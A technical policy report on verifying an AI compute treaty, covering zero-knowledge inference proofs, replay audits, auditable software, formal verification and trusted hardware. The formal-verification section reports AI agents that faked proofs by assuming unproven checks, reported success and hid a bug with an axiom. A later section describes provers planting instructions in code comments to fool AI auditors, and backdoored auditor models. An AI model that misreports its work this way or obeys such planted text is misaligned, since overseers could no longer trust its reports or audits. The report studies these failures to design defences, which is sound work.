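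Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For each request, the provider then records the whole calculation and proves that it used the committed weights and followed the rules. The proof covers only the active parts of the model and shows that they were chosen correctly, without revealing which parts they were.

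In the main test, each request was 1,024 tokens long and the proof covered only the next token, showing that the model scored it highest. Checking every token of a reply took no measurable extra time. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the timings from Anthropic's technical report. One H100 chip needed 58 seconds to prove a single request, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24. Each proof was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, ran on a smaller machine and took 14.3 hours to prove about the same amount of work for the same model. Its proof was 93.6 gigabytes.

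According to the technical report, proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary "prefill", the stage in which a model reads a prompt, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Prefill uses chips very efficiently because it handles all the tokens at once, so the multiple would probably be lower against the slower work of writing an answer. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the GPU time used for prefill.

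FlashProve's other advance is a formal verification of its protocol in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Two programs check FlashProve's proofs, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++. The formal verification covers only the slow program, but both gave the same result on every test.

Pogorelec explains that some gaps remain. The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions, and Anthropic does not promise that they match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the right claims. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it could not make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, so the verifier is better protected than the prover. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a proposed successor,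 notes that the proof of zero knowledge covers single requests, while the 72-fold figure comes from batches.

The prototype has other limits:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than commercial services offer.
- It proves a whole-number version of the model with 4-bit weights. A real service uses fractional arithmetic and might occasionally pick a different word.
- The model must always choose the top-scoring token or use a fixed random seed.
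- The model's architecture is public.
- Proofs arrive after the reply, so a user may act on a tampered answer before anyone detects it.

*FlashProve-Next* aims to hide the architecture and handle ordinary fractional arithmetic within a certified tolerance. It saves work by proving only random samples of the calculation.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, so a break in elliptic-curve cryptography would not affect its proofs. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed uses include letting regulators confirm that a company serves only approved models. Developers also have their own reasons to pay for this technology. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions protection against insiders who tamper with a model in use.

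### Why training is harder to prove

The weights stay fixed while a model answers questions, so one commitment covers millions of requests. Training changes the weights at every step, so the prover has to commit to the new weights and the optimiser's state each time, which means a million commitments for the example run.

Each step also contains more to prove. Working out the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, and the optimiser then needs a division and a square root for every weight, both of which are awkward to express as equations. Training also needs more precision. Four bits per weight are enough to run Llama 4 Maverick, but a training step may change a weight by less than a thousandth of its value. Coarse whole numbers would round that change to zero, so the proof needs larger numbers and tables.

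Each answer from a finished model can have its own proof, independent of the others, but a claim that a training run produced certain weights depends on every step in order.

Suppose, for illustration, that proving a training run took 70 times as much computing as the training itself. Nobody has measured this for a large model, and for the reasons above the real figure would probably be higher. Proving the whole example run would occupy its 20,000 chips for almost 17 years, or 1.4 million chips for 87 days. It would cost about $5.9 billion, compared with $84 million for the training, and take as much computing as 42 runs at the treaty's cap. Shavit suggested that developers might accept an overhead of 1%, so the computing needed for the proof would have to fall by a factor of several thousand.

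### Proofs compared with replay

The table compares three ways to audit the 10,000 segments of the example run, using the same illustrative 70-fold cost.

| | Replay 300 segments | Prove 300 segments | Prove every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret files go | Into the trusted cluster | They stay with the prover | They stay with the prover |
| Chance of finding one false segment | 3% | 3% | Practically 100% |
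| Cost | $2.5 million | $176 million | $5.9 billion |
| Hardware the verifier must trust | The trusted cluster | Its own computer | Its own computer |

The last row is the best argument for proofs. A proof of a false statement would fail verification no matter who made or tampered with the chips that produced it. Each state could check the proof at home, on a computer it built and with a program it wrote, so the trusted cluster would be unnecessary.

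A proof is less certain than the table suggests if the run used ordinary chip arithmetic. The results of that arithmetic will not satisfy whole-number equations exactly, so the prover must either train in whole numbers, which is slower and may harm the model, or prove that each result falls within a tolerance. Within that tolerance, the prover could push the weights slightly in one direction at every step, as it could with an inexact replay.

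VeriML (2021) already had the prover commit to every training iteration and then prove a few chosen at random. If proofs take 70 times as much compute as the training they cover, then 1% of the example run's compute would be enough to prove only one or two segments. Proving about 143 separate steps would be a better use of that compute. This would have a 76% chance of finding at least one false step if 1% of all steps were false, but only a 4% chance if 300 of the million steps were false.

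*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively favors replay in an isolated facility, with proofs as the alternative if they mature. Both methods would use random samples from records the prover had already committed to. Preferring replay seems right for the next few years, but a treaty need not use the same method for every claim.

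Zero-knowledge proofs are already practical for small computations, such as calculating a training run's total operations from its settings. A prover could show that the settings in its committed record imply a total of less than 10^26 FLOP without disclosing the model's size or the number of steps. The calculation takes a few thousand multiplications, so even a very inefficient proof would be quick. Auditors would still need to use replay to show that the run used those settings.

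Proofs could also settle disputes over a replay. Once the two sides have narrowed a disagreement to one step, the prover could prove that the step was computed correctly instead of showing it to a referee. At a 70-fold overhead, 1,000 chips could do this in about three hours, for around $6,000. But the prover would have to plan for it before training, because proof systems handle ordinary hashes such as SHA-256 inefficiently, and proving that 2.8 terabytes of weights match such a hash would be a huge job. The record should therefore include a second commitment in a form that suits the proofs.

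### What no proof can show

Even a flawless proof of all million steps would show only that those steps lead to the committed weights. The prover could still have invented the training history, so the rules on starting weights and data order remain necessary.

Proving that a training history is true can also leave a violation undetected. The prover could secretly train a teacher model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, use it to write training data for the example model, and then prove every step of the example run. The proof would be valid but would not show that the teacher existed.

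The same problem affects a treaty that allows only inference. 孙 notes that FlashProve could confirm that a company did the inference it declared, but could not rule out that it was also training other models. A proof does not show which chips did the work, so a company that claimed to need 20,000 chips to serve its customers might be serving them with 15,000 and training on the rest.

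## Writing auditing software that rival states can both inspect

Replaying segments, checking hashes and counting operations all require a program that reads the prover's secrets. The prover will worry that the program leaks them, and the verifier will worry that the prover has altered the program so that every run passes. Neither will trust a program that the other wrote alone, so both must be able to inspect all of the code.

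### Five requirements and where they conflict

The software should meet five requirements:

- It is small enough to read. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 50 hours for a program of 10,000 lines, and 25 working years for one of 10 million.
- Its source code is public in full. Either side could hide a leak in a part that only it had seen, and outside experts may find mistakes that both governments missed.
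- It is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. Either side can then have an audit repeated, and nobody can hide a message in choices the program was free to make.
- It can send out nothing except the agreed result. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, the example model's 400 gigabytes would be gone in under an hour.
- It runs without an inspector present. The example run lasts 87 days, and an inspector who stayed for all of them would learn a lot about the prover's methods.

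A careful reader can miss malicious code even in a very small program. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a competition for malicious code that looks innocent, was about nuclear inspections. Entrants had to write a short program that compared a warhead's radiation readings with a reference but reported a false match in certain cases. The winner hid the flaw in a mismatch between two number formats.

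Replay makes it hard to keep the program small. To repeat a segment, the trusted cluster has to run the prover's secret training code on top of AI libraries and chip drivers with millions of lines of code. It is probably best to split the software in two. A small core would check the hashes, compare the weights and control the only output channel. The training code would run in a sealed compartment without access to that channel. The core would keep the committed end checkpoint out of the compartment so that the training code could not copy it. The core could also spot-check the matrix multiplications, to within rounding error, using the random-list trick that zero-knowledge proofs build on.

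The wall around the compartment then becomes critical, and an ordinary operating system is a poor choice for it. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that people have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors, programs that isolate several systems running on one machine, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system written just for audits could also leave out graphics and most drivers.

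Publishing the code helps cheaters as well as reviewers. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some details of a verification system and keeping others secret. That would be awkward here, because the prover would have good reason to distrust any secret part of a program that reads its weights. The audit's unpredictability has to come instead from choosing segments at random. The program remains deterministic as long as the random number counts as one of its inputs.

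Auditing software is difficult to repair when it runs alone and reveals almost nothing. If it crashes, engineers will want a detailed log, which may contain secrets. The software could therefore report only "pass", "fail" or "could not finish", and leave the log inside the prover's facility. A prover with something to hide would try to cause the third result every time, so the treaty should count repeated failures to finish as a failed audit.

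### From source code to a running copy

People review source code, but a computer runs the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from that code. The parties could produce the binary from the source code as follows.

1. Reviewers from both sides agree on a final version of the source code and record its hash.
2. Each side compiles it at home, with the same tools and settings, and the two compare hashes of the result.
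3. Both sides sign the hash of the binary together with the agreed settings, such as the compute cap and the tolerance for replays. A perfect copy of the program would be useless if somebody had set the cap to 10^27.
4. The auditing machine starts only software that carries both signatures, and reports the hash of what it is running. (This report is an attestation, and it is only as good as the hardware behind it.)

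Step 2 depends on reproducible builds. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that the same source code and build environment should produce a bit-identical output, so comparing outputs exposes malicious code added by a compromised build machine. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. The compiler may write the date or a folder name into the file, or process the source files in a different order. The build instructions have to keep the date, folder name and file order the same in every build.

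Identical results prove little if both sides used the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in 1984. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, and can add its own malicious code whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, so that neither the program's source code nor the compiler's shows any sign of tampering.

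A method called diverse double-compiling solves most of this problem by using independent compilers. Suppose the parties want to use compiler A, whose source code they have. China compiles that source code with an unrelated Chinese compiler, C. The result, A1, has different instructions from A but should behave the same. China then uses A1 to compile A's source code again to produce A2. If A has no Trojan and was built from that source code by a copy of itself, A2 matches A bit for bit. A Trojan in A would show up as a difference, unless C contained a matching one. The United States does the same with an American compiler. An attacker would have to corrupt all three compilers in the same way to fool both countries.

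### Updates, bugs and keys

The two-signature rule should also apply to every later version. Each version needs a number, and the machine should refuse to run any version numbered lower than the last one it ran. Otherwise, the prover could reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

Preventing one side from stopping the software is harder. If each version expired after a year, either government could end the audits by refusing to sign the next one, so versions should not expire. The verifier does not need the ability to stop training through this program and should not have it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The prover owns the building and can always cut the electricity. No software can prevent this, so a missing result, like missing data, has to count as a failed check.

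Bugs will be a continual problem, particularly now that AI models are good at finding them. A government that discovers a flaw in its own favour has a reason to keep it secret. This is another reason to publish the code, since outsiders can then look for flaws and claim a reward. When somebody finds a possible leak, the prover should be able to pause the audits for up to, say, two weeks while both sides test a fix. During the pause, the prover would keep recording the run and store every checkpoint until the auditor had drawn its segments. For the example run, this would require about 4.5 petabytes of extra storage, or $90,000 of disks. If a bug let violations go undetected, the fixed version should repeat earlier audits on whatever records still exist.

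Each government could divide its signing key among five officials, any three of whom could sign together. One traitor or stolen device would then not be enough to sign anything. If a key leaked, its owner would withdraw it and name a new one, which the other side would countersign. Withdrawing a key must block only future versions. If it also disabled the installed copy, a government could stop the audits by claiming its key had been stolen. If the other side refused to countersign a replacement key, a neutral panel could approve it instead, but the panel should have no power to approve new code.

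The chip's designer may also hold a signing key, since hardware designers can normally sign firmware updates by themselves. Baker and colleagues conclude that verifiers who distrust the designer would need a secure way to revoke that authority.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. For the core of the auditing software, the specification might require that the program never accesses memory outside its own area, that it sends only one of the three agreed results, and that it reports "pass" exactly when every hash matches and every replayed segment is within tolerance.

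The last clause is necessary because a program could send only permitted results and still leak information, for example by reporting "pass" or "fail" according to one bit of the prover's weights.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for software that changes, and redoing them after each bug fix would have taken too long under a treaty. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material, and that verifying it again after one feature was added took about a person-year.

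AI has changed this. Donaldson, who left formal verification for software testing around 2014 because verification would not scale, thinks models improved sharply in late 2025. A simple program can check a proof even when finding it is hard, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't let a false proof through. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used AI to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, an Anthropic model turned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

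This arrangement suits rivals particularly well. The United States could accept a proof that a Chinese model wrote, because it could check the proof with its own software.

The project closest to what a treaty needs comes from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building the method, and uncovered 11 bugs. They proved their theorem about the compiled binary, so it holds even if the compiler is faulty or malicious. Each time they changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within hours.

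One theorem in the xv6 proof limits what the whole system can print. If a user types the command `echo hello world`, the only possible responses are "hello world" and certain listed errors. An auditing machine needs a similar theorem about its three results. The xv6 proof also covers running an unverified program in a restricted compartment without endangering the rest of the system. But that program can still print anything, which the auditing software would have to prevent.

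The theorem also does not rule out one program leaking information to another, and it does not guarantee that the system will ever print anything. An auditing program that never reported anything, including violations, would satisfy a theorem of this kind.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof cannot show that the specification is right. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software in an estimated twentieth to fortieth of the usual human time, though that estimate rests on a single comparison. An agent had swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key, but the software still passed all 49,280 of the prover's checks because nobody had specified the fields' order. The error was discovered only when the program tried to communicate with an independently written one.

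Treaty parties could copy that last test by each writing their own version of the core from the same specification. If the two versions gave different results for the same record, that would reveal a bug in one of them or an ambiguity in the specification.

Many proofs, including Philipp's, also cover only the source code, so they depend on the compiler translating it correctly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid that assumption but rely on a mathematical model of the processor, in which they found and fixed a bug. The real chip may differ from the model in other ways. Secrets can also leak through the time a calculation takes or the power it draws, which ordinary proofs of correctness don't cover. The supporting software can contain bugs too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs and finding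 a memory error in the runtime, the unverified code that the program ran on.

AI agents sometimes cheat at proofs, too. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some of the checks, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. An agent working on xv6 changed the code and added an axiom that covered up a bug. A theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original state at every restart. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. A hostile government could plant such flaws deliberately. Reviewers can ignore the million or so lines of proof, but they have to read the final theorem, its definitions and the list of axioms it depends on.

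In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that each gap between the property people want, the specification, the program and reality causes serious difficulty. He says that if a proof of an AI system's safety assumes a model of the world, people still have to show that the model is accurate. He also considers the weights of even small language models far too complicated to verify.

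His objection about weights is convincing, but it does not affect the core, which only has to hash and compare them. Moving the problem from the code to the specification also helps here, since two delegations can argue over a few pages of specification much more easily than over 10,000 lines of code. Hatfield-Dodds himself broadly favours using AI to build verified tools, as one approach among several. Formal verification of the auditing software's core now looks affordable enough that a treaty should require it. The AI libraries used in replay will take longer to verify, but Donaldson's Keystone project, which aims to build verified software for running language models, is a start.

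### Claims that need judgement

Suppose a treaty bans reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. A fixed test can look for the usual reinforcement-learning code, but it may miss the workaround mentioned earlier, ordinary training on the model's own best answers. A human expert who read the code would probably notice the workaround, but would also remember any secrets the code contained.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an AI model inspect the private data. The two sides agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores user data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO". The system must retain nothing between uses, control every route by which information enters or leaves,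 and use a model that is trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions can be only partly met, and that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise suggests that an AI system both sides trust could check complex properties without revealing secrets, but says this requires favourable developments in AI. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed confidential analysis by AI models as a question for future research.

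*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype that runs models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside trusted execution environments. The hardware signs a statement that links the model's hash, the inputs and the output. Every answer takes the same number of tokens, so its timing reveals nothing about its length. Because the models answer in free text, a second model from a different company checks each answer for secrets and has it rewritten if necessary. Duddu and He report negligible leakage, even under attack. However, the second model and the judge that scored paraphrased leaks were both copies of Qwen3-8B, so the test may have missed leaks that this model tends to overlook.

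A treaty could avoid most of that problem by limiting the software's output to "yes" or "no". The main risk would then be a wrong answer, which Duddu and He did not design their attacks to cause.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate tricks

If the prover changes its training code 2,000 times during a run and the AI model checking the code wrongly flags 1% of the changes, there will be 20 false alarms. Somebody then has to look at the secret code, and using the AI model was supposed to make that unnecessary.

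Shumailov and colleagues tested the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by asking it whether colourings of 1,000 small networks were valid, meaning that no two linked points had the same colour. The model recognised only 14% of the valid ones, though today's models are far better. Gemini more often succeeded in writing a correct program to check the colourings. Treaty parties could similarly have AI models write fixed tests for banned methods, then review and sign those tests like the rest of the software. This keeps the AI model out of the audit itself, though the tests will catch only methods that somebody has thought of.

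Deliberate tricks are a more serious problem, because the prover writes the text that the model reads. It could put instructions to the model in a comment, or give a banned method an innocent name. A simple program could remove the comments and replace the names before the model sees the code. But a prover with a copy of the model can try thousands of harmless-looking variations until the model answers "no". Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make this easier. A deterministic auditor is even easier to fool, because a trick that works in the prover's own tests will also work in the audit.

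The parties could again address this by making the prover commit to its code first. They could approve 20 models and, after the prover commits, use a public random number to pick five of them. If the code fools 15 of the 20, the chance that it fools all five is 19%. However, a trick that fools one model often fools others, which weakens this protection.

### Whose model is it?

Both sides can rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that outsiders cannot do this with a trained model, so a hash cannot reveal a backdoor planted during training. An American model might have hidden instructions to ignore a certain phrase in American code, and a Chinese model might have the same for Chinese code. Even fully open weights would not rule out a backdoor, for the reason Hatfield-Dodds gives.

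Using one model from each side helps only partly. The prover's model adds nothing if it always answers "no". The verifier's model could raise false alarms to force an inspection, or answer "yes" whenever the code contained a technique the verifier wanted to know about. A model from a third country would work only if that country's developers were both skilled and incorruptible.

The two sides could also train an auditor together, using exact replay so that each could repeat the entire run. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 3.8×10^23 FLOP, or 11 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, though exact arithmetic would add some time. A model with ten times as many parameters would take nearly four months. Repeating the run would rule out secret changes to the weights, but somebody could still have planted poisoned text in the training data. The model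 would also be much weaker than the best commercial ones, and probably easier to fool.

For now, if an AI auditor reports a violation, that could justify a closer look, but a report of no violation should not count as evidence that the prover has complied. A treaty that must be verifiable soon should have rules that fixed tests can check, even if those rules also ban some harmless training methods.

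## The hardware on which the auditing software has to run

Even though both governments can read every line of the auditing software, the prover can still run something else. If the verifier connects to the prover's machine and asks for the hash of the program it is running, an altered program can send back the hash of the genuine one. Harder questions do not help, because the prover can keep a copy of the genuine program and use it to answer them. The prover could also run the genuine program inside a simulated computer and change the numbers in the program's memory as it runs. The program could not detect this, since everything it can measure comes from the simulator.

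The evidence must therefore come from hardware that the prover cannot secretly control. The candidates are security features that chip makers already sell, a separate trusted cluster, and new monitoring processors sealed in with each AI chip.

### Security features already in the chips

Chip makers developed trusted execution environments for cloud customers who do not want the owner of a data centre to read their data. In an audit, the owner is the prover, who already knows the data. The verifier cares instead that the owner cannot alter the program while it runs and that the hardware signs a statement identifying the program.

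Nvidia's version, called confidential computing, works on its last three generations of AI chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin), according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it starts up on the H100, a Hopper chip.

1. Secure boot: the chip's first instructions come from memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. They check Nvidia's signature on the firmware of a small security processor before running it. That processor checks the firmware of the next one in the same way, and so on down the chain.
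2. Encrypted channels: the AI chip and the computer's main processor agree on a secret and derive keys from it for the traffic between them. A firewall then blocks the machine's owner from the protected memory and most of the chip's controls.
3. Identity: Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. The chip mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which it uses to sign reports.
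4. Certificates: a chain of five certificates links the report-signing key to the chip's identity, and the chip's identity to Nvidia's root certificate. The checking program uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the others.
5. Attestation: the chip signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. The checking program downloads the expected values from another Nvidia service and compares them.

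The AI chip's report covers only its own firmware and driver, so none of these steps identifies the auditing software. That software starts inside a protected virtual machine on a main processor made by Intel or AMD. The processor signs a separate report that includes a hash of the software it loaded, and the verifier compares this hash with the one that both governments signed. The audit therefore relies on both the maker of the AI chip and the maker of the main processor.

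Until recently, the protection was also too small in scale for training. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor the direct links between chips. Blackwell chips introduced both kinds of encryption. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a Blackwell system that can protect groups of up to eight chips, although the machine's owner still runs the software that manages the switches between them. The latest system, Vera Rubin, protects a whole rack of 72 AI chips as one unit, and Nvidia says the system's chips are in full production. The example run's 20,000 chips would fill 278 of these racks, and the auditing software would have to collect reports from every rack and make sure that traffic between racks was also protected.

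In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the protection slows training and inference. They ran the same jobs on one machine with eight Blackwell chips, with the protection on and then off. The protection slowed training by 10–13%, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips, and slowed well-configured inference by only 1–3%. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they did not test traffic between machines, which a run on 20,000 chips depends on. If the training figure held at that scale, protecting the whole example run would cost about $10 million. Protecting only the machines that do the replays would cost around $300,000.

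### Who holds the keys

Nvidia installs the identity keys, signs the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs the server that confirms the certificates. Anyone who controlled all this could issue a valid certificate for a simulated chip, or sign firmware that sent false reports. A Chinese verifier auditing an American company would have to trust that the US government had not asked Nvidia to do either. A Chinese prover using Nvidia chips would worry instead that Nvidia might withdraw its certificates during a dispute and make honest audits fail. The United States would have the same doubts about chips from Huawei.

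These suspicions have precedents. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They also argue that commercial chip makers defend against less demanding threats than a treaty would involve, and rush to release products before their competitors, which leaves less time for security testing.

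Inspecting the chips would not be enough to show that they can be trusted. Nvidia publishes so little about the design that Gu and colleagues had to study it by intercepting messages between its software and the chip and comparing them with its patents. Publishing the full design would help, but a finished chip may not match it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing only the impurities that control how transistors behave, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 report led by Ben Harack, notes that techniques for checking the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it.

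Researchers have also defeated protections of this kind through physical access to the machine, which the prover always has.

### A trusted cluster inside the data centre

The parties could each bring their own chips instead of looking for one that both sides trust. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute develops this idea in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. In this design, both sides have to inspect and trust only simple parts with no computing logic, mainly glass splitters that copy a light signal and one-way data links. Everything more complicated exists in several versions that check each other.

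Cankaya's worked example follows one request to a finished model.

1. Devices on the network hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips, and send the hashes to both sides. The prover keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part of it represents.
2. At some later time, the verifier picks a random sample of the hashes. The request enters the audit area over a one-way link.
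3. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Splitters send identical copies to at least three small clusters inside the prover's data centre. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. None has any connection to outside networks except these controlled links.
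4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and applies the treaty's rules to the result.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
6. The verdict passes through a converter that belongs to the prover. It turns the light signal into an electrical one and back again, and can randomise the timing, so the verifier's cluster cannot hide a message in the pulses. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which checks that the prover has not changed the verdict.

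Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. If a cluster breaks down or someone has tampered with it, the clusters' outputs will differ, and the two sides investigate.

For a training run, the commitments to checkpoints and data could replace the traffic hashes. This would be easier than recording the traffic, because chips exchange far more data in training than a model exchanges with its users. But the record would then come from the prover alone.

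The clusters need fast AI chips to repeat the work, but those chips are too complicated for anyone to trust completely. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster's hardware much as the auditing software can be split. A small, simple computer makes the comparison, while ordinary AI chips do the calculation without receiving the prover's claimed result. The closest precedent is TrustGuard, a device that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. Its prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough for formal verification.

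The clusters also have to reach identical results on different hardware. Cankaya proposes using the recorded settings to imitate the original order of rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet built for speed. Nobody has shown that the method works for large training runs.

Memory wiping is an optional extra defence. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random positions and times the answers. A machine still holding hidden data would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing part from another machine would take measurably longer. Wiping the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. Cankaya proposes this for the prover's own AI machines, but the prover would probably also want it for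 the audit clusters, which hold its checkpoints after every replay.

### How large and how secure the cluster must be

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should use parts already on the market and take weeks or months to install. For the example run, replaying 300 segments in 90 days takes about 580 chips. Three clusters would need 1,740 chips, which is almost 9% of the number used in the run and just under the 10% limit.

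Cankaya suggests that the audit area could be as small as three server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 1% of the 20,000 chips in the example. But each cluster could then replay only 37 segments in 90 days, which gives a 31% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false. Replaying 300 would take about two years. An audit area of that size would suit inference better than training, because an auditor can check many short requests with little computation.

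The arrangement also puts the prover's weights on a machine that the verifier supplied. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the audit area could matter, so the area needs stricter shielding than the rest of the data centre, along with guards, cameras and filters on the power lines. The area is small enough to guard closely. The draft leaves open how to securely install the clusters and supply them with power.

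### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a single "neutral mutually verified data center" that the states would build, maintain and guard together. While the prover's chips ran, either their confidential-computing features or devices on the network would produce commitments to the code and data. The prover would later reveal the data inside the neutral data centre, and the verifier could bring secret tests. Agreed programs would process the data and the tests, and only the results would leave the centre. The states would also inspect and continuously monitor the hardware in the prover's own data centres.

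This has some advantages over Cankaya's plan. The states would have only one site to secure, and the verifier would not have to take secret tests into a building the prover owns. The main disadvantage is that the prover's data has to travel. A single checkpoint from the last week of the example run is almost the finished model. A rival could record the encrypted transfer and wait for someone to break the encryption, which seems less far-fetched after the announcements of December 2026. A treaty could reduce this risk by having replays done on site and reserving the neutral data centre for tests the verifier insists on keeping secret.

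Harack and colleagues think the rules for computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, possibly sooner. They estimate that separate verification devices, installed outside the AI chips, could be ready in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. The neutral data centre has no detailed plan yet, and they list drawing one up as a research priority.

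### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

Replay tests a record that the prover made. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that trusted hardware make the record instead. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between each AI chip and the outside world, and all data and instructions would pass through it. An enclosure would surround the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secret keys the device needs to sign statements. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

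In the example run, 20,000 guarantee processors would each count the operations on one chip. They would exchange signed totals and produce a single statement that the run used less than 10^26 FLOP, without disclosing the exact total. They could also record which data and programs the chips used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what such a processor needs, including enough speed for the checks, a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and, ideally, signatures that resist quantum computers.

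The processors could enforce rules as well as check them, for example by stopping a run that passed the cap. Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional. They also suggest that a chip could stop working unless its guarantee processor installed an update every few months. That would keep the security up to date, but a government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign an update. Auditing software that expires has the same drawback, with less serious consequences.

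Aarne and Petrie see three ways to get rivals to trust the design. The rivals could review an existing design, create a new one together and justify every choice, or duplicate the critical parts. With duplication, each side would make its own guarantee processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie have duplication raising the cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, though they have not priced a real design.

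The factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. This would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000, and would be practically certain to find one if the manufacturer had tampered with all 20,000 in the example run. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which the sampling would have a 0.1% chance of finding. The sampling therefore protects the verifier from a large secret training run much better than it protects the prover from theft.

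Petrie and colleagues describe how early versions could be much simpler, combining existing confidential-computing features with a custom network card that monitors a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. They are confident that some form of the technology is feasible, but expect these versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Reaching a very high standard of physical security and developing the verification methods "could take several years".

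### Choosing between them

| | Existing chip features | Trusted cluster | Guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can existing data centres use it? | Yes, if they have recent chips | Yes, with machines added beside the existing ones | Only in improvised early versions |
| Cost | Training 10–13% slower, measured on eight chips | Almost 9% more chips for 300 replays on three clusters | Perhaps 5–10% of the chip's price |
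| Time | On sale now, but not secure enough against states | Weeks or months is Cankaya's aim; a few years for Harack and colleagues' full scheme | Several years |
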